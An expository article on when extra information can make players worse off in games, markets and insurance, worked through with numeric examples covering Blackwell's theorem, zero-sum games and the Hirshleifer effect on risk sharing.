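# The Negative Value of Information in Strategic Settings

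## What information is worth to a single decision-maker

Information has a negative value when a person or group can expect to do worse with it than without it. This never happens to someone who decides alone and learns for free, since at worst she can ignore what she learns. But in strategic settings, meaning games, markets and races in which each person's payoff depends on what others do, extra information can harm the person who receives it, everyone involved, or people who took no part. Economists have studied such losses in insurance, cooperation and competition between firms, and more recent work applies the same tools to races between developers of artificial intelligence. The subject matters for rules on what an insurer may learn about its customers, which figures competing firms may share, and what an AI developer must report and to whom.

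The solitary decision-maker is the benchmark for all of this.

### One choice under uncertainty

A fruit grower must decide this evening whether to pick her crop or leave it on the trees overnight. If she picks it now, it sells for 60 dollars. If she leaves it to ripen, it sells for 100 dollars if the night stays clear and for nothing if frost comes. Whether frost comes is the *state*, the unknown fact that affects her payoff. She thinks the chance of frost is one in four, and this belief, held before she learns anything more, is her *prior*. Given this prior, leaving the crop has an expected value of 0.75 × 100 = 75 dollars, which is more than 60, so she leaves it.

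Now she gets a free forecast, "frost" or "clear", which is right 80 per cent of the time whichever state holds. Each evening's forecast is a *signal*. The *information structure* (statisticians often call it an experiment) specifies how likely each signal is in each state. She then uses Bayes' rule to revise her belief into a *posterior*. Forecasts of frost come on 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35 per cent of evenings. Frost follows 20 of every 35 such forecasts, so her posterior after hearing one is about 57 per cent.

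| Forecast | Chance of this forecast | Posterior chance of frost | Expected payoff from leaving | Payoff from picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.35 | 57% | 43 | 60 |
| Clear | 0.65 | 8% | 92 | 60 |

She picks the fruit if the forecast is for frost and leaves it if the forecast is for clear weather. This raises her expected payoff from 75 to 81, so the forecast is worth 6. A perfect forecast would let her pick on exactly the frosty nights. Her expected payoff would then be 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 100 = 90, so a perfect forecast is worth 15, the most any forecast of frost can be worth to her.

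A forecast that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing to her, because it changes her belief but never her action. When it predicts frost, she thinks the chance of frost is one in three, and leaving the fruit still has the higher expected payoff (67 against 60). A forecast that is right with probability $q$ is worth zero when $q$ is between one half and two thirds, and $45q - 30$ when $q$ is higher.

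Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, writes the general definition as the difference between two expected payoffs:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid s]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)]$$

Here $\theta$ is the state, $s$ the signal, $a$ the action and $u$ the payoff. The person chooses after seeing the signal in the first term and before seeing it in the second. In Liang's example, the payoff is 1 for correctly guessing which of two equally likely states holds, and a signal that is right with probability $q$ is worth $q - 1/2$. Any accuracy above 1/2 has value there because the guesser is indifferent without the signal. The grower already prefers one action, so a signal has value to her only if it is accurate enough to change her choice.

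The theorem that $V$ is never negative is usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage. The grower's figures show how the proof works. If we weight each payoff by the chance of its forecast, leaving contributes 15 and picking 21 in the frost row, while leaving contributes 60 and picking 39 in the clear row. With the forecast, she takes the larger entry in each row, for a total of 21 + 60 = 81. Without it, she must take the same column in both rows, which gives 75 for leaving or 60 for picking. Choosing the best entry in each row always gives at least as much as choosing one column for all the rows, and it gives more unless a single action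 is best whatever the signal.

### Why value is judged before the signal arrives

The theorem concerns expected payoffs, and the grower will sometimes regret following the forecast. On 15 evenings in 100, frost is forecast but doesn't come, and she sells for 60 a crop that would have fetched 100. On 20 evenings she picks and frost comes, which saves her 60. On the other 65 she does what she would have done without the forecast. Her average net gain per evening is 0.20 × 60 − 0.15 × 40 = 6, the same figure as before. Someone who looked only at the 15 bad evenings would wrongly conclude that the forecast harms her.

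When the grower hears "frost", her expected payoff drops from 75 to 60 because she learns of a danger that was already there. Given what the forecast has revealed, her old plan of leaving the fruit is worth only 43, so she is better off for having heard even this bad news. Her posteriors must also average out to her prior (0.35 × 57 per cent plus 0.65 × 8 per cent is 25 per cent), so she cannot expect the news to be bad on balance.

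For these reasons, the value of information is a property of the information structure, calculated before any signal arrives. Strategic settings add another reason to calculate it in advance. Other people react to what they believe someone will know, often before that person knows it, and a legislature must write a disclosure rule before seeing what the rule will reveal.

### Blackwell's theorem

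The grower ranks forecasts by what they are worth to her. Another grower, with different prices and a different prior, might rank them in another order. Can one information structure be better than another for every decision-maker?

David Blackwell, a mathematician then at Howard University, took up this question in 1951. One structure is a *garbling* of another if its signals can be produced by adding noise to the other's signals, where the noise does not depend on the state. The 60 per cent forecast is a garbling of the 80 per cent one because someone with the better forecast can roll a die and reverse the forecast on a one or a two, which makes it right exactly 60 per cent of the time. By Blackwell's theorem, one structure is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem, for every prior, if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. The first is then *more informative*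 in Blackwell's sense.

One direction of the proof needs almost no mathematics. Suppose the second structure is a garbling of the first, and take any plan that a person might follow with the second. If she has the first structure, she can add the noise to her signal herself and then apply the plan to the result. In every state she takes each action with the same probability as she would with the second structure, so her expected payoff is the same. Her best plan with the first structure is therefore at least as good as her best plan with the second. In the extreme case, the second structure provides no information, and she can copy any plan by ignoring her signal.

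The converse is harder to prove. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved it only for problems with two possible states and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, then gave a new proof that also covers infinitely many. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, presents a version of the argument as a two-player game. A challenger draws up a table of losses, one for each state and each signal of the second structure. An opponent chooses how to add noise to the first structure, and tries to keep the expected loss no higher than it would be under the second. If the first structure is at least as good in every decision problem, the opponent can do this for any single table. Nash's theorem on two-player games then implies that one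 choice of noise works for all tables. That noise must reproduce the second structure exactly. If it produced some signal more often in some state than the second structure does, the challenger could assign a loss to that signal in that state alone, and the expected loss would be higher than under the second structure.

Informativeness can also be described in terms of beliefs, and both Börgers and Liang include this description among the equivalent conditions. The 60 per cent forecast moves the grower's belief in frost from 25 per cent to either 33 or 18. The 80 per cent forecast moves it to 57 or 8, and the perfect one to 100 or 0. More informative structures spread the posteriors further apart around the same average. This spreading cannot make her worse off, because a person who can fit her action to her belief does at least as well, on average, at two spread-out beliefs as at their average.

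Many pairs of information structures cannot be ranked. Suppose a grower faces either frost or hail, and one forecaster detects only frost while another detects only hail. Adding noise to either forecast cannot produce the other. A grower with heaters will prefer the frost forecast, while a grower with nets will prefer the hail forecast.

The result requires that the information be free, that getting it not change the state, and that the person update by Bayes' rule. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) draws on work by Whitmeyer on a family of updating rules that resemble Bayes' rule in structure. For every rule in that family except Bayes' rule itself, there is some decision problem in which the more informative experiment leads to a lower payoff. So a person who misreads evidence can lose by getting more of it, even when no other player is involved. This failure differs from the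 strategic one, though the two may be hard to tell apart in real markets.

### When other people are involved

With several players, an information structure specifies which signal each player receives in each state. A player's strategy specifies an action for every signal he might receive. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only his own, given what he knows. Economists use equilibrium to predict how players will act on their information. The value to a player of moving from one information structure to another is therefore the difference between his expected payoffs in an equilibrium under each. When a game has more than one equilibrium, a claim that information hurts must specify which equilibria it compares.

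Blackwell's ranking does not carry over to games in general because new information can shift the equilibrium against a player, as Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel note in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020). How the other players respond depends on what they know about that player's information. Suppose a frost forecast reaches a valley of rival growers. It is *public* if it hangs on the market noticeboard, where everyone sees it and knows that everyone does. It is *private* if one grower subscribes to it and the others know that she does, but not what she learns. It is *secret* if she subscribes and the others have no idea. A secret forecast doesn't change how the others behave, so she can take their behaviour as given, and the argument for the solitary grower still applies to her. If they know that she subscribes, they can adjust to that whether or not she ever uses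 the forecast. In intermediate cases, rivals merely suspect that she is informed. Liang handles one such case by including whether the other player is informed as a second unknown in the state.

Information is public only if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The technical term is common knowledge. The email game, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989 and Liang works through, shows how much this can matter. Two players each choose A or B. In the usual state, both gain if both choose A. In the rarer state, both gain if both choose B, but a player who chooses B alone loses more than he would have gained if both had chosen it. If the rarer state is public, both choosing B is an equilibrium. Suppose instead that only the first player observes the state. When it is the rarer one, his computer emails the second player, whose computer sends a confirmation.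 The first computer confirms that message in turn, and the exchange continues until a message is lost, which can happen to each message with a small probability.

If the second player has received no message, he thinks the usual state is more likely and chooses A. If the first player has sent one message and received no reply, he reasons that his message is more likely to have been lost than the reply, so the second player is probably choosing A, and he chooses A too. The same reasoning applies to each additional message. In the only equilibrium where the first player chooses A in the usual state, both players always choose A, even after a hundred confirmations, when both know that choosing B together would give them a higher payoff.

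It also matters who bears a loss. A player may be worse off for learning something if rivals know that he has learned it and change their behaviour. All the players may be worse off, as when news destroys an arrangement that had benefited each of them. Or the players may gain while outsiders lose. Suppose two growers exchange forecasts, each earns 10 more, and their customers pay 30 more for fruit. The exchange is worth 20 to the growers, but its *social* value, the sum over everyone affected, is −10.

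### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theorems give the firmest results on when information hurts. Each one covers every game in some class, but it doesn't show how often harm occurs in practice or how large it is. A solved model covers a single case, such as one insurance market or one race. The modeller computes the equilibrium with and without the information and finds which assumption determines whether the information helps or hurts. This proves that harm is possible under the model's assumptions, but not that any real market or race satisfies them. When a small change to the model reverses the result, the model is better read as a list of things to measure.

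In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and can change the information structure while holding everything else fixed, so a difference in behaviour has a clear cause. Experiments also test whether people play anything like the equilibrium. But students playing for small sums may not behave as firms or governments do. Market data come from people with real money at stake, but other conditions usually change when new information arrives. A disclosure law may pass in the same year as a tax change, for example. Researchers also observe prices and quantities rather than the expected payoffs the theory describes. A historical case can show that a mechanism operated at least once, among the people whose decisions mattered. However, nobody can rerun the case with the information withheld, and historians are more likely to write about disclosures that had dramatic consequences than about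 those that had none.

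## Theorems on when information can and cannot hurt a player

Ann and Ben bet on a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Ann names a colour aloud, and then Ben names one. If they name the same colour, each gets 2 dollars, whether or not it is right. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets 6 dollars and the other gets nothing. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe this game and credit it to *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003).

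When neither has seen the card, Ben does best to name the colour that Ann did not. Each is then right half the time and expects 3, while copying her would give him only 2. If Ann looks at the card and Ben sees her do it, he expects her to name the true colour. Naming the other colour would then leave him with nothing, so he copies her and each gets 2. Her looking costs each of them a dollar. If she had looked without his knowledge, he would have named the other colour as before, and she would have received 6.

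| Who has seen the card | Ann expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| Ann, and Ben knows it | 2 | 2 |
| Ann, in secret | 6 | 0 |
| Both, publicly | 2 | 2 |
| Ben, and Ann knows it | 1 | 4 |

In the last row, Ben names the true colour and Ann's guess matches it half the time. His information helps him and lowers her payoff by 2.

### Why Ann cannot simply ignore the card

Like the solitary grower, Ann can act as if she had learned nothing, in her case by naming a colour at random. But this would restore her old payoff of 3 only if Ben believed she was guessing and so went back to naming the other colour. If he did believe it, Ann would get 6 by naming the true colour and only 3 by guessing, so she would stop guessing. Ben can work this out, so he doesn't believe she is guessing. Blackwell's proof doesn't cover this case because it holds everything fixed except the decision-maker's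 own action, and Ben's behaviour changes once Ann is informed. If Ann could bind herself to guessing, say by letting Ben watch her choose a colour with a coin toss, she would get her 3 back, and she would pay up to a dollar to be able to do this.

The same problem arises when the information concerns a rival's move. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) uses the textbook case of two manufacturers. For illustration, suppose that production costs nothing and that the good sells for 12 minus the firms' total output. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm sees the other's output before choosing its own, the leader produces 6 and earns 18, while the follower's best reply is to produce 3 and earn 9. The follower would like to announce that it will produce 4 whatever it sees, because the leader would then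 produce only 4. But once the leader has produced 6, sticking to 4 would earn the follower 8 instead of 9, so the announcement isn't credible.

Both examples are cases of a more familiar fact, that extra options can hurt a player. Before she looks, Ann has two plans, "say red" and "say black". Once she has looked, she has two more, "name the true colour" and "name the wrong one", and Ben copies her because she can now name the true colour. Gossner (2010) proves in *Ability and knowledge* that more information always gives a player more strategies. The paper also proves the converse, that whenever some players have more strategies in one game than in another, we can interpret the difference as a difference in what those players know.

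Information can also leave its holder less sure of what others will do. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) studies global games, in which each player receives his own signal about a common state and must guess how the other will act. It shows that the better-informed player can earn less than the worse-informed one, even when the equilibrium is unique. The better-informed player may know the state exactly and still face more uncertainty about his rival's action.

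There is no general rule about who gains and who loses from information. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples in which information helps both players, only the player who receives it, only the player who does not, or neither.

### Information that others do not know about

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that economists build such examples by comparing the equilibria of two different games. In one, Ben knows that Ann has looked, and in the other he knows that she has not, so his information has changed along with hers. Neyman puts both situations inside one larger game, changes only one player's information, and proves that this player cannot be worse off at equilibrium. As with the secret frost forecast, the other players behave the same way in both situations.

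For example, suppose that in the card game Ben knows how likely Ann is to have seen the card, but never learns whether she did. She names the true colour if she knows it and guesses otherwise.

If the chance that Ann looked is one in five, the colour she names is right 60 per cent of the time. Ben then names the other colour, which earns him 0.4 × 6 = 2.40 on average, more than the 2 he would get by copying her. Ann gets 6 if she looked and expects 3 if she didn't. If the chance is three in five, she is right 80 per cent of the time. Naming the other colour would earn Ben only 1.20, so he copies her, and Ann gets 2 whether she looked or not. In both cases, Ann does at least as well if she looked as if she didn't. She loses a dollar in the second case because Ben believes she probably looked, and she loses it even when she didn't.

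This explains where the harm comes from, but the losses in the table are still real. A government that decides whether insurers may see genetic tests changes what everyone knows about everyone else's information, so it needs to make the comparison between two games that Neyman rejects. His theorem rules out harm to a player who learns something, but only while the other players don't know about it.

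### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Here a player's own extra information never hurts him, even if his opponent knows about it. Every plan guarantees its owner some minimum, which is what he gets when the opponent makes the best possible reply. The highest minimum that he can guarantee himself is the *value* of the game,

$$v = \max_{\sigma}\,\min_{\tau}\ \mathbb{E}[u(\theta,\sigma,\tau)]$$

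where $\sigma$ is his plan, $\tau$ his opponent's, $\theta$ the state and $u$ his payoff. In any equilibrium of a finite zero-sum game, he gets exactly $v$. Extra information adds plans to his list and removes none. An old plan guarantees as much as it did before, because the guarantee already assumed the worst reply. So $v$ cannot fall.

Information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker because he can ignore it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022) point out in *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* that this argument does not carry over to a player in a zero-sum game, because his opponent's equilibrium behaviour may change. The information still cannot hurt him, because no change in his opponent's behaviour can push him below the payoff he can guarantee himself.

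By the 1970s, economists had begun to extend the theory of information's value from single decisions to zero-sum games, as in Ponssard's *The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations* (1974). Gossner and Mertens did preliminary work on ranking whole information structures in 2001, and Pęski found the complete ranking for finite games in 2008. He proved that a structure M is at least as good as a structure N for Ann in every zero-sum game against Ben exactly when the two can be made identical by adding noise to Ann's signals in M and to Ben's signals in N. One direction is easy to see. Starting from N, adding the noise to Ben's signals leaves Ann no worse off, and the result is the same as M with noise added to Ann's signals. Removing that noise gives M and again leaves her no worse off. Conversely, if no such noise exists, Ann does strictly better under N than under M in some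 zero-sum game.

The ranking holds even in repeated games, where a player who uses his information may reveal it through his moves. *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) shows that when only one side receives information, one information structure is better for that side than another in every such game exactly when it is more informative in Blackwell's sense.

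The results above concern a player's own information. An announcement to both players can hurt one of them. *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) gives a small example. Ann picks top or bottom while Ben picks left or right. Ben pays Ann 1 if the result is top-left. In one of two possible states, he also pays her 1 if it is bottom-right. All other results pay nothing. If the two states are equally likely, the game's value to Ann is as follows.

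| Who knows the state | Value to Ann |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1/3 |
| Ann only | 1/2 |
| Both | 1/4 |

In the state where Ben loses only at top-left, an informed Ben picks right and loses nothing. An uninformed Ben can't safely pick right, because he may lose 1 by doing so in the other state. An announcement therefore hurts Ann because of what it tells Ben. It cannot hurt both of them, since their payoffs sum to zero. Lehrer and Rosenberg also prove that when both players learn the same things, each further piece of news can help or harm Ann by any amount, in any order. When only Ann learns, the game's value to her never falls, and that is the only restriction on how it changes.

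Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2021), in *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures*, derive a formula for the largest gain or loss that a change of information can cause in any zero-sum game whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Suppose two states are equally likely, Ann gets a signal that is right about the state 80 per cent of the time, and Ben knows nothing. The formula shows that the signal is worth at most 0.6 to Ann in any such game, which is what it would be worth if she simply won 1 for guessing the state correctly and lost 1 for guessing wrongly. They also find that the problem in the email game disappears when the players' interests are opposed. As lost messages become rarer, the value of every zero-sum game approaches its value when the state is common knowledge.

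### Games with shared interests

At the other extreme, all the players receive the same payoff. The best joint plan they can follow with the information they have is an equilibrium, because a player who gained by departing from it would raise everyone's payoff, and the plan would not have been the best. If the players receive more information, they can still follow the old plan, so the best plan with the added information is at least as good.

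Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010) showed how to rank information structures for such games. Ranking them is harder with several players than with one because the players' signals may be correlated, which helps them coordinate. Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025) review that work in *Comparison of Oracles* and explain that the right notion of added noise depends on the solution concept. If the players can coordinate through shared randomness, for example, the noise added to their signals may be correlated across players. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022) use this kind of correlated noise to show that more information cannot hurt a team playing a zero-sum game against another team.

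The same paper shows that information can leave players much worse off when their interests overlap only in part. In a two-player version of its example, each player chooses a number between 0 and 1. Both want to be close to a hidden number and close to each other, but a player who hits the hidden number exactly causes the other a loss of 2. When neither knows the number, both choose one half, and each has an expected loss of 1/6. When both know it, both hit it and each loses about 2, because missing on purpose would not stop the other player from hitting it.

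Bassan and colleagues state the most general condition, which is that exactly one of the payoff combinations the players could reach with the better information is Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody can do better without somebody doing worse. Everyone then agrees on the best result. They prove that this result is an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium under any less informative structure gives any player more. The condition always holds for a single decision-maker and for players with identical payoffs. It fails in the card game, where the payoff pairs (6, 0), (0, 6) and (3, 3) are all efficient.

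A converse also holds. For any set of feasible payoffs (within a broad geometric class) that has more than one efficient point, there is a game with those feasible payoffs in which a player strictly prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. So no weaker condition on feasible payoffs alone can guarantee that information doesn't hurt a player. But there may be other games with the same feasible payoffs in which it never does.

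Both results concern the best equilibrium. Players who learn more may not reach it, and in the email game they don't.

### What an outsider can bring about

Another way to compare information structures is by the outcomes that someone with further information could produce by passing it on. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study an outsider, the "maven", who knows something relevant to a game he does not play in. They measure his power by the set of outcomes he can make the game's only equilibrium. A maven who has seen Ann and Ben's card can leave them with 3 each by saying nothing, 2 each by announcing the colour, or 1 for Ann and 4 for Ben by telling Ben alone. If both players have already seen the card, they get 2 each whatever he does.

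In 2016 Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris turned this observation into a theorem. They consider players who already have some information and may receive more, and they define an outcome as the probability of each combination of actions in each state. They show that one information structure allows a smaller set of attainable outcomes than another in every game exactly when it is more informative, in a sense that extends Blackwell's to several players. This is because a player follows a recommendation only if it is in his interest given everything he knows, and better information gives him more occasions to refuse.

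The fruit grower of the previous section is a one-person example of this. She picks her crop if she thinks the chance of frost is at least 40 per cent, and her prior is 25 per cent. An adviser who sees the weather in advance could get her to pick on any share of evenings from zero to 62.5 per cent. To reach 62.5 per cent, he recommends picking on every frosty evening and on just enough clear ones that frost follows 40 per cent of his recommendations. If she already knows the weather, she picks only on the frosty 25 per cent of evenings, whatever he recommends.

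A smaller set of outcomes is not necessarily better for the players. When Ann and Ben both see the card, they lose the outcome in which each expected 3. A designer choosing the best structure for some purpose therefore has reason to care how much the players know beforehand.

Lagziel and colleagues apply a similar idea to *oracles*, information sources that can make only public announcements. An oracle can tell certain states apart and can reveal all, some, or none of this information. One oracle dominates another if, in every game and for any announcement rule the other could use, it has a rule that produces exactly the same set of equilibrium outcomes.

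In their example, two rock bands arrive in the same city and must each choose whether to play today or tomorrow. A storm will come on one of those days. Each band wants to play on the dry day, preferably alone. If both know the weather, both play on the dry day and earn $1 million each. If only Band 1 knows, then in one equilibrium Band 2 picks a day at random, and Band 1 expects to earn $1.8 million and Band 2 $450,000. Informing Band 2 as well lowers Band 1's expected earnings by $800,000, raises Band 2's by $550,000, and lowers their total by $250,000.

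A public forecast can inform one band alone if the bands already know different things. Suppose there are two kinds of weather system, type 1 and type 2, and either can bring the storm on either day. Band 1 knows only that the truth is one of two possibilities, such as "type 1 today or type 2 tomorrow". Band 2 knows the day if the system is type 1 but not if it is type 2. A forecaster who publicly announces the type tells Band 1 the day and tells Band 2 nothing new. A forecaster who knows only the day must inform both bands or neither.

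When announcements contain no randomness, one oracle dominates another if and only if it can reproduce the beliefs the other would give all the players at once, given what each already knows. In the example, one forecaster always sees the type but sees the day only when the type is 2. He still dominates the forecaster who sees only the day. The condition is stricter if oracles can randomise. If the players' own knowledge does not divide the states into separate commonly known groups, the dominant oracle must be able to distinguish every pair of states that the other can. By that test, neither forecaster dominates the other. Comparing two public sources of information therefore requires knowing what their audience already knows and whether the sources can add noise.

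### Several equilibria

When a game has several equilibria, the value of information depends on which ones we compare. Suppose a player's equilibrium payoffs are 3 and 5 without a forecast and 4 and 6 with it. The forecast is worth 1 if we compare the two worse equilibria or the two better ones. It is worth −1 if the players move from the 5 to the 4, and 3 if they move from the 3 to the 6. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that there is no well-defined way to make the comparison in general.

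The objection does not undermine the basic finding, because information can hurt a player even when all of each game's equilibria give the same payoffs. Each row of the card-game table gives the payoffs in every equilibrium of that game, except in the secret case, where Ben has a false belief. The manufacturers' game has one equilibrium before the change in information and one after, provided we require the follower to respond sensibly to whatever output it sees. In zero-sum games, all equilibria give a player the same payoff, which is one reason theorists have concentrated on them.

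For other games, Bertschinger and colleagues propose that we change the information by a very small amount and follow one equilibrium as it moves. Let $\lambda$ stand for the features of the game that may change, such as the noise in each player's signal. The marginal value of information for a small change $\delta\lambda$ is

$$\frac{\langle \nabla V,\ \delta\lambda\rangle}{\langle \nabla f,\ \delta\lambda\rangle}$$

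where $V$ is the player's expected payoff along the chosen equilibrium and $f$ is the amount of information he has, measured for instance by how far his signal shifts his beliefs on average. They prove that in almost every game this value can be negative unless we restrict which changes are allowed.

The result holds even for a person who decides alone, because unless payoff and information increase fastest in exactly the same direction, some small change will raise one and lower the other. For example, a grower with heaters can lose if her forecaster becomes a little worse at predicting frost and much better at predicting hail. She then has more information by the measure $f$, but her new forecast is not more informative in Blackwell's sense. The result therefore doesn't show that more information in Blackwell's sense is harmful in almost every game.

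Another reply is to compare whole sets of equilibria. Lagziel and colleagues require the dominant oracle to reproduce the other's set exactly, because an oracle cannot choose which equilibrium the players will reach, and a larger set might add outcomes that are worse for everybody. This approach avoids an arbitrary choice of equilibrium, but it leaves many pairs of oracles unranked and does not predict which outcome to expect.

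### From every game to one game

A theorem that information can be harmful in some class of games guarantees only that it is harmful in at least one game in the class. Gensbittel and colleagues remark that comparing equilibrium payoffs becomes trivial when all games are allowed. Someone free to choose the payoffs can make almost any difference in information matter a great deal.

The positive theorems are easier to apply because we can check their conditions, but real situations seldom meet them exactly. The theorems may still be informative when the conditions nearly hold. Suppose Ann's and Ben's payoffs always add up to within ε of a constant. Ann can guarantee herself the value of the zero-sum game with her payoffs, and Ben, by protecting his own payoff, can keep her from getting more than 2ε above that value. Extra information cannot lower her guarantee, so it can lower her payoff by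 at most 2ε. In the card game, the two payoffs add up to 4 or 6, which are both within 1 of 5, so ε is 1. Ann could therefore have lost at most 2 by looking, and she lost 1.

The bound is of little use when the players have a lot to gain or lose together. An insurer and its customers all gain from trade but disagree about the price, and competing firms would all like higher prices but want to take each other's customers. In such cases the general theorems allow information to either help or hurt a player, and which it does depends on the payoffs and on when each party learns what.

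## Models of insurance: information that arrives before risk is shared

Cara and Dan grow grain on opposite sides of a hill. In a wet year Cara harvests 9 tonnes and Dan 1, and in a dry year Cara harvests 1 and Dan 9. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Each grower's utility is the square root of their consumption, so both are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. If nobody can predict the weather, they agree before the season to pool their harvests, and each consumes 5 tonnes whatever the weather.

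Now suppose a perfect public forecast arrives before they have agreed. The grower who is about to harvest 9 has no reason to share, because the other can offer nothing in return. Before the forecast arrives, each therefore faces an even chance of ending up with 9 or 1. The expected utility is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as the utility of a certain 4. The forecast leaves each worse off by the equivalent of 1 of the 5 tonnes they would get by sharing, even though it is free and accurate and the total harvest is 10 either way. Economists call this loss the *Hirshleifer effect*, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971.

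A less accurate forecast does less damage. If Cara and Dan believe after hearing it that a wet year has probability $p$, they can still insure each other at odds that match this belief. Cara then consumes her expected harvest, $1 + 8p$, and Dan consumes $9 - 8p$, whatever the weather. Their consumption still depends on $p$, because the forecast arrived before they could insure against what it would predict.

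| Accuracy of the forecast | Consumption of the luckier grower | Consumption of the other | Certain amount worth the same to each beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| 60% | 5.8 | 4.2 | 4.97 |
| 80% | 7.4 | 2.6 | 4.69 |
| 100% | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |

Better forecasts spread beliefs further apart, as in Blackwell's theorem. The fruit grower, who decided alone, gained from this because she could fit her action to her belief. Cara and Dan have no action to improve, and the wider spread in their beliefs makes their consumption vary more.

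A private forecast can also cause this harm. If only Cara sees a perfect forecast and Dan knows that she does, he expects her to offer to pool only when her own harvest will fail. He refuses, and both are left with the gamble worth 4. If Dan doesn't know she has the forecast, she pools in dry years and declines in wet ones. Before she sees the forecast, that is worth 6.9 to her and 2.6 to him.

### Private gain without social value

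*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) was mainly about how much people would spend on this kind of foreknowledge. Its main example is an economy of many identical people who consume only corn. Each has 100 units now and will have either 200 next year in a good state, with probability 0.6, or 80 in a bad state. Utility is the sum of the logarithms of consumption in the two years. People can trade claims to next year's corn in either state, but since they are identical, prices settle where no one wants to trade. A claim to one unit in the good state costs 0.3 units of current corn, and a claim to one unit in the bad state costs 0.5.

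Suppose one person privately learns that the good state is coming. His 80 units of bad-state corn are worthless, but nobody else knows this, so he sells them for 40 and buys 133 more units of good-state corn. He does even better by speculating. He puts his entire wealth of 200 into good-state claims at the old price, publishes the news, and sells some of them when the price rises to 0.5.

| Who knows next year's state | Consumption now and next year, good state | Consumption now and next year, bad state | Expected utility |
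|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100, 200 | 100, 80 | 9.54 |
| Everybody | 100, 200 | 100, 80 | 9.54 |
| One person, who only rearranges his own consumption | 100, 333 | 100, 200 | 10.21 |
| One person, who speculates | 167, 333 | 250, 200 | 10.88 |

Foreknowledge benefits the speculator as much as nearly doubling his consumption in both years would. His gain comes from the people who traded with him, and the community as a whole gains nothing because there is no more corn than before. So people may spend real resources to learn something slightly earlier than others, with no benefit to the community.

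Differences of opinion make the overspending worse. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs 100 dollars to stage and produces 5 dollars' worth of knowledge about horses. An owner who is sure that his horse is the fastest expects to win 90 dollars by betting on it, which isn't enough to pay for the race. But several owners, each equally sure of his own horse, will share the cost and stage the race.

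In the corn economy a public announcement does no harm, since identical people have no risks to share. Once people hold different endowments, the announcement moves prices, which helps some people and hurts others, and nobody knows beforehand which group he will be in. Hirshleifer concludes that such people would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded; Cara and Dan would each pay up to a tonne.

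### Earlier contracts and better production

The outsider can announce the forecast without doing harm once trading is over. If Cara and Dan sign their agreement in winter and the forecast comes in spring, each still consumes 5 tonnes. The agreement has to be binding, because in a wet year Cara would rather keep her 9 tonnes.

Information can also raise output. Hirshleifer adds an investment to the corn economy. Each person can give up 1 unit of current corn for 2.5 extra units next year, in whichever state he chooses. At the original prices, the extra corn is worth 1.25 in the bad state and 0.75 in the good one, so everyone invests for the bad state. Even a person who privately knows that the good state is coming invests for the bad one, because he can sell his claims to the extra corn at those prices before others learn that it won't exist. His knowledge improves production only if it reaches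 other people and changes prices. If the news is public before people invest, everyone invests for the state that will occur.

Cara and Dan must weigh this benefit against their lost insurance. Suppose the forecast lets them choose better seed, which multiplies both harvests by $k$. Without insurance, each has an expected utility of $2\sqrt{k}$, against $\sqrt{5}$ with no forecast. The forecast therefore makes them better off only if $k > 1.25$, a rise in output of more than 25 per cent. With logarithmic utility they would be more averse to risk, the uninsured gamble would be worth only 3, and output would have to rise by more than 67 per cent. If they had agreed to pool their harvests before the forecast, any increase in output would make them better off. Announcing the forecast after people have insured but before they plant avoids the trade-off.

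Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, study the same trade-off in a model of a whole economy. They call the gain from better individual decisions the *Blackwell effect* and weigh it against the Hirshleifer effect.

### When everyone loses

A market is *complete* if people can trade a claim on every state. In such a market, a public forecast before trade cannot make everybody better off. Instead of letting consumption depend on the forecast, each person could receive in each state the average of what they would have consumed in that state under the different forecasts. Total consumption in each state is unchanged, and risk-averse people like the average at least as much. People could therefore do just as well without the forecast, and trade in a complete market where nobody has information already leaves no way to make everyone better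 off.

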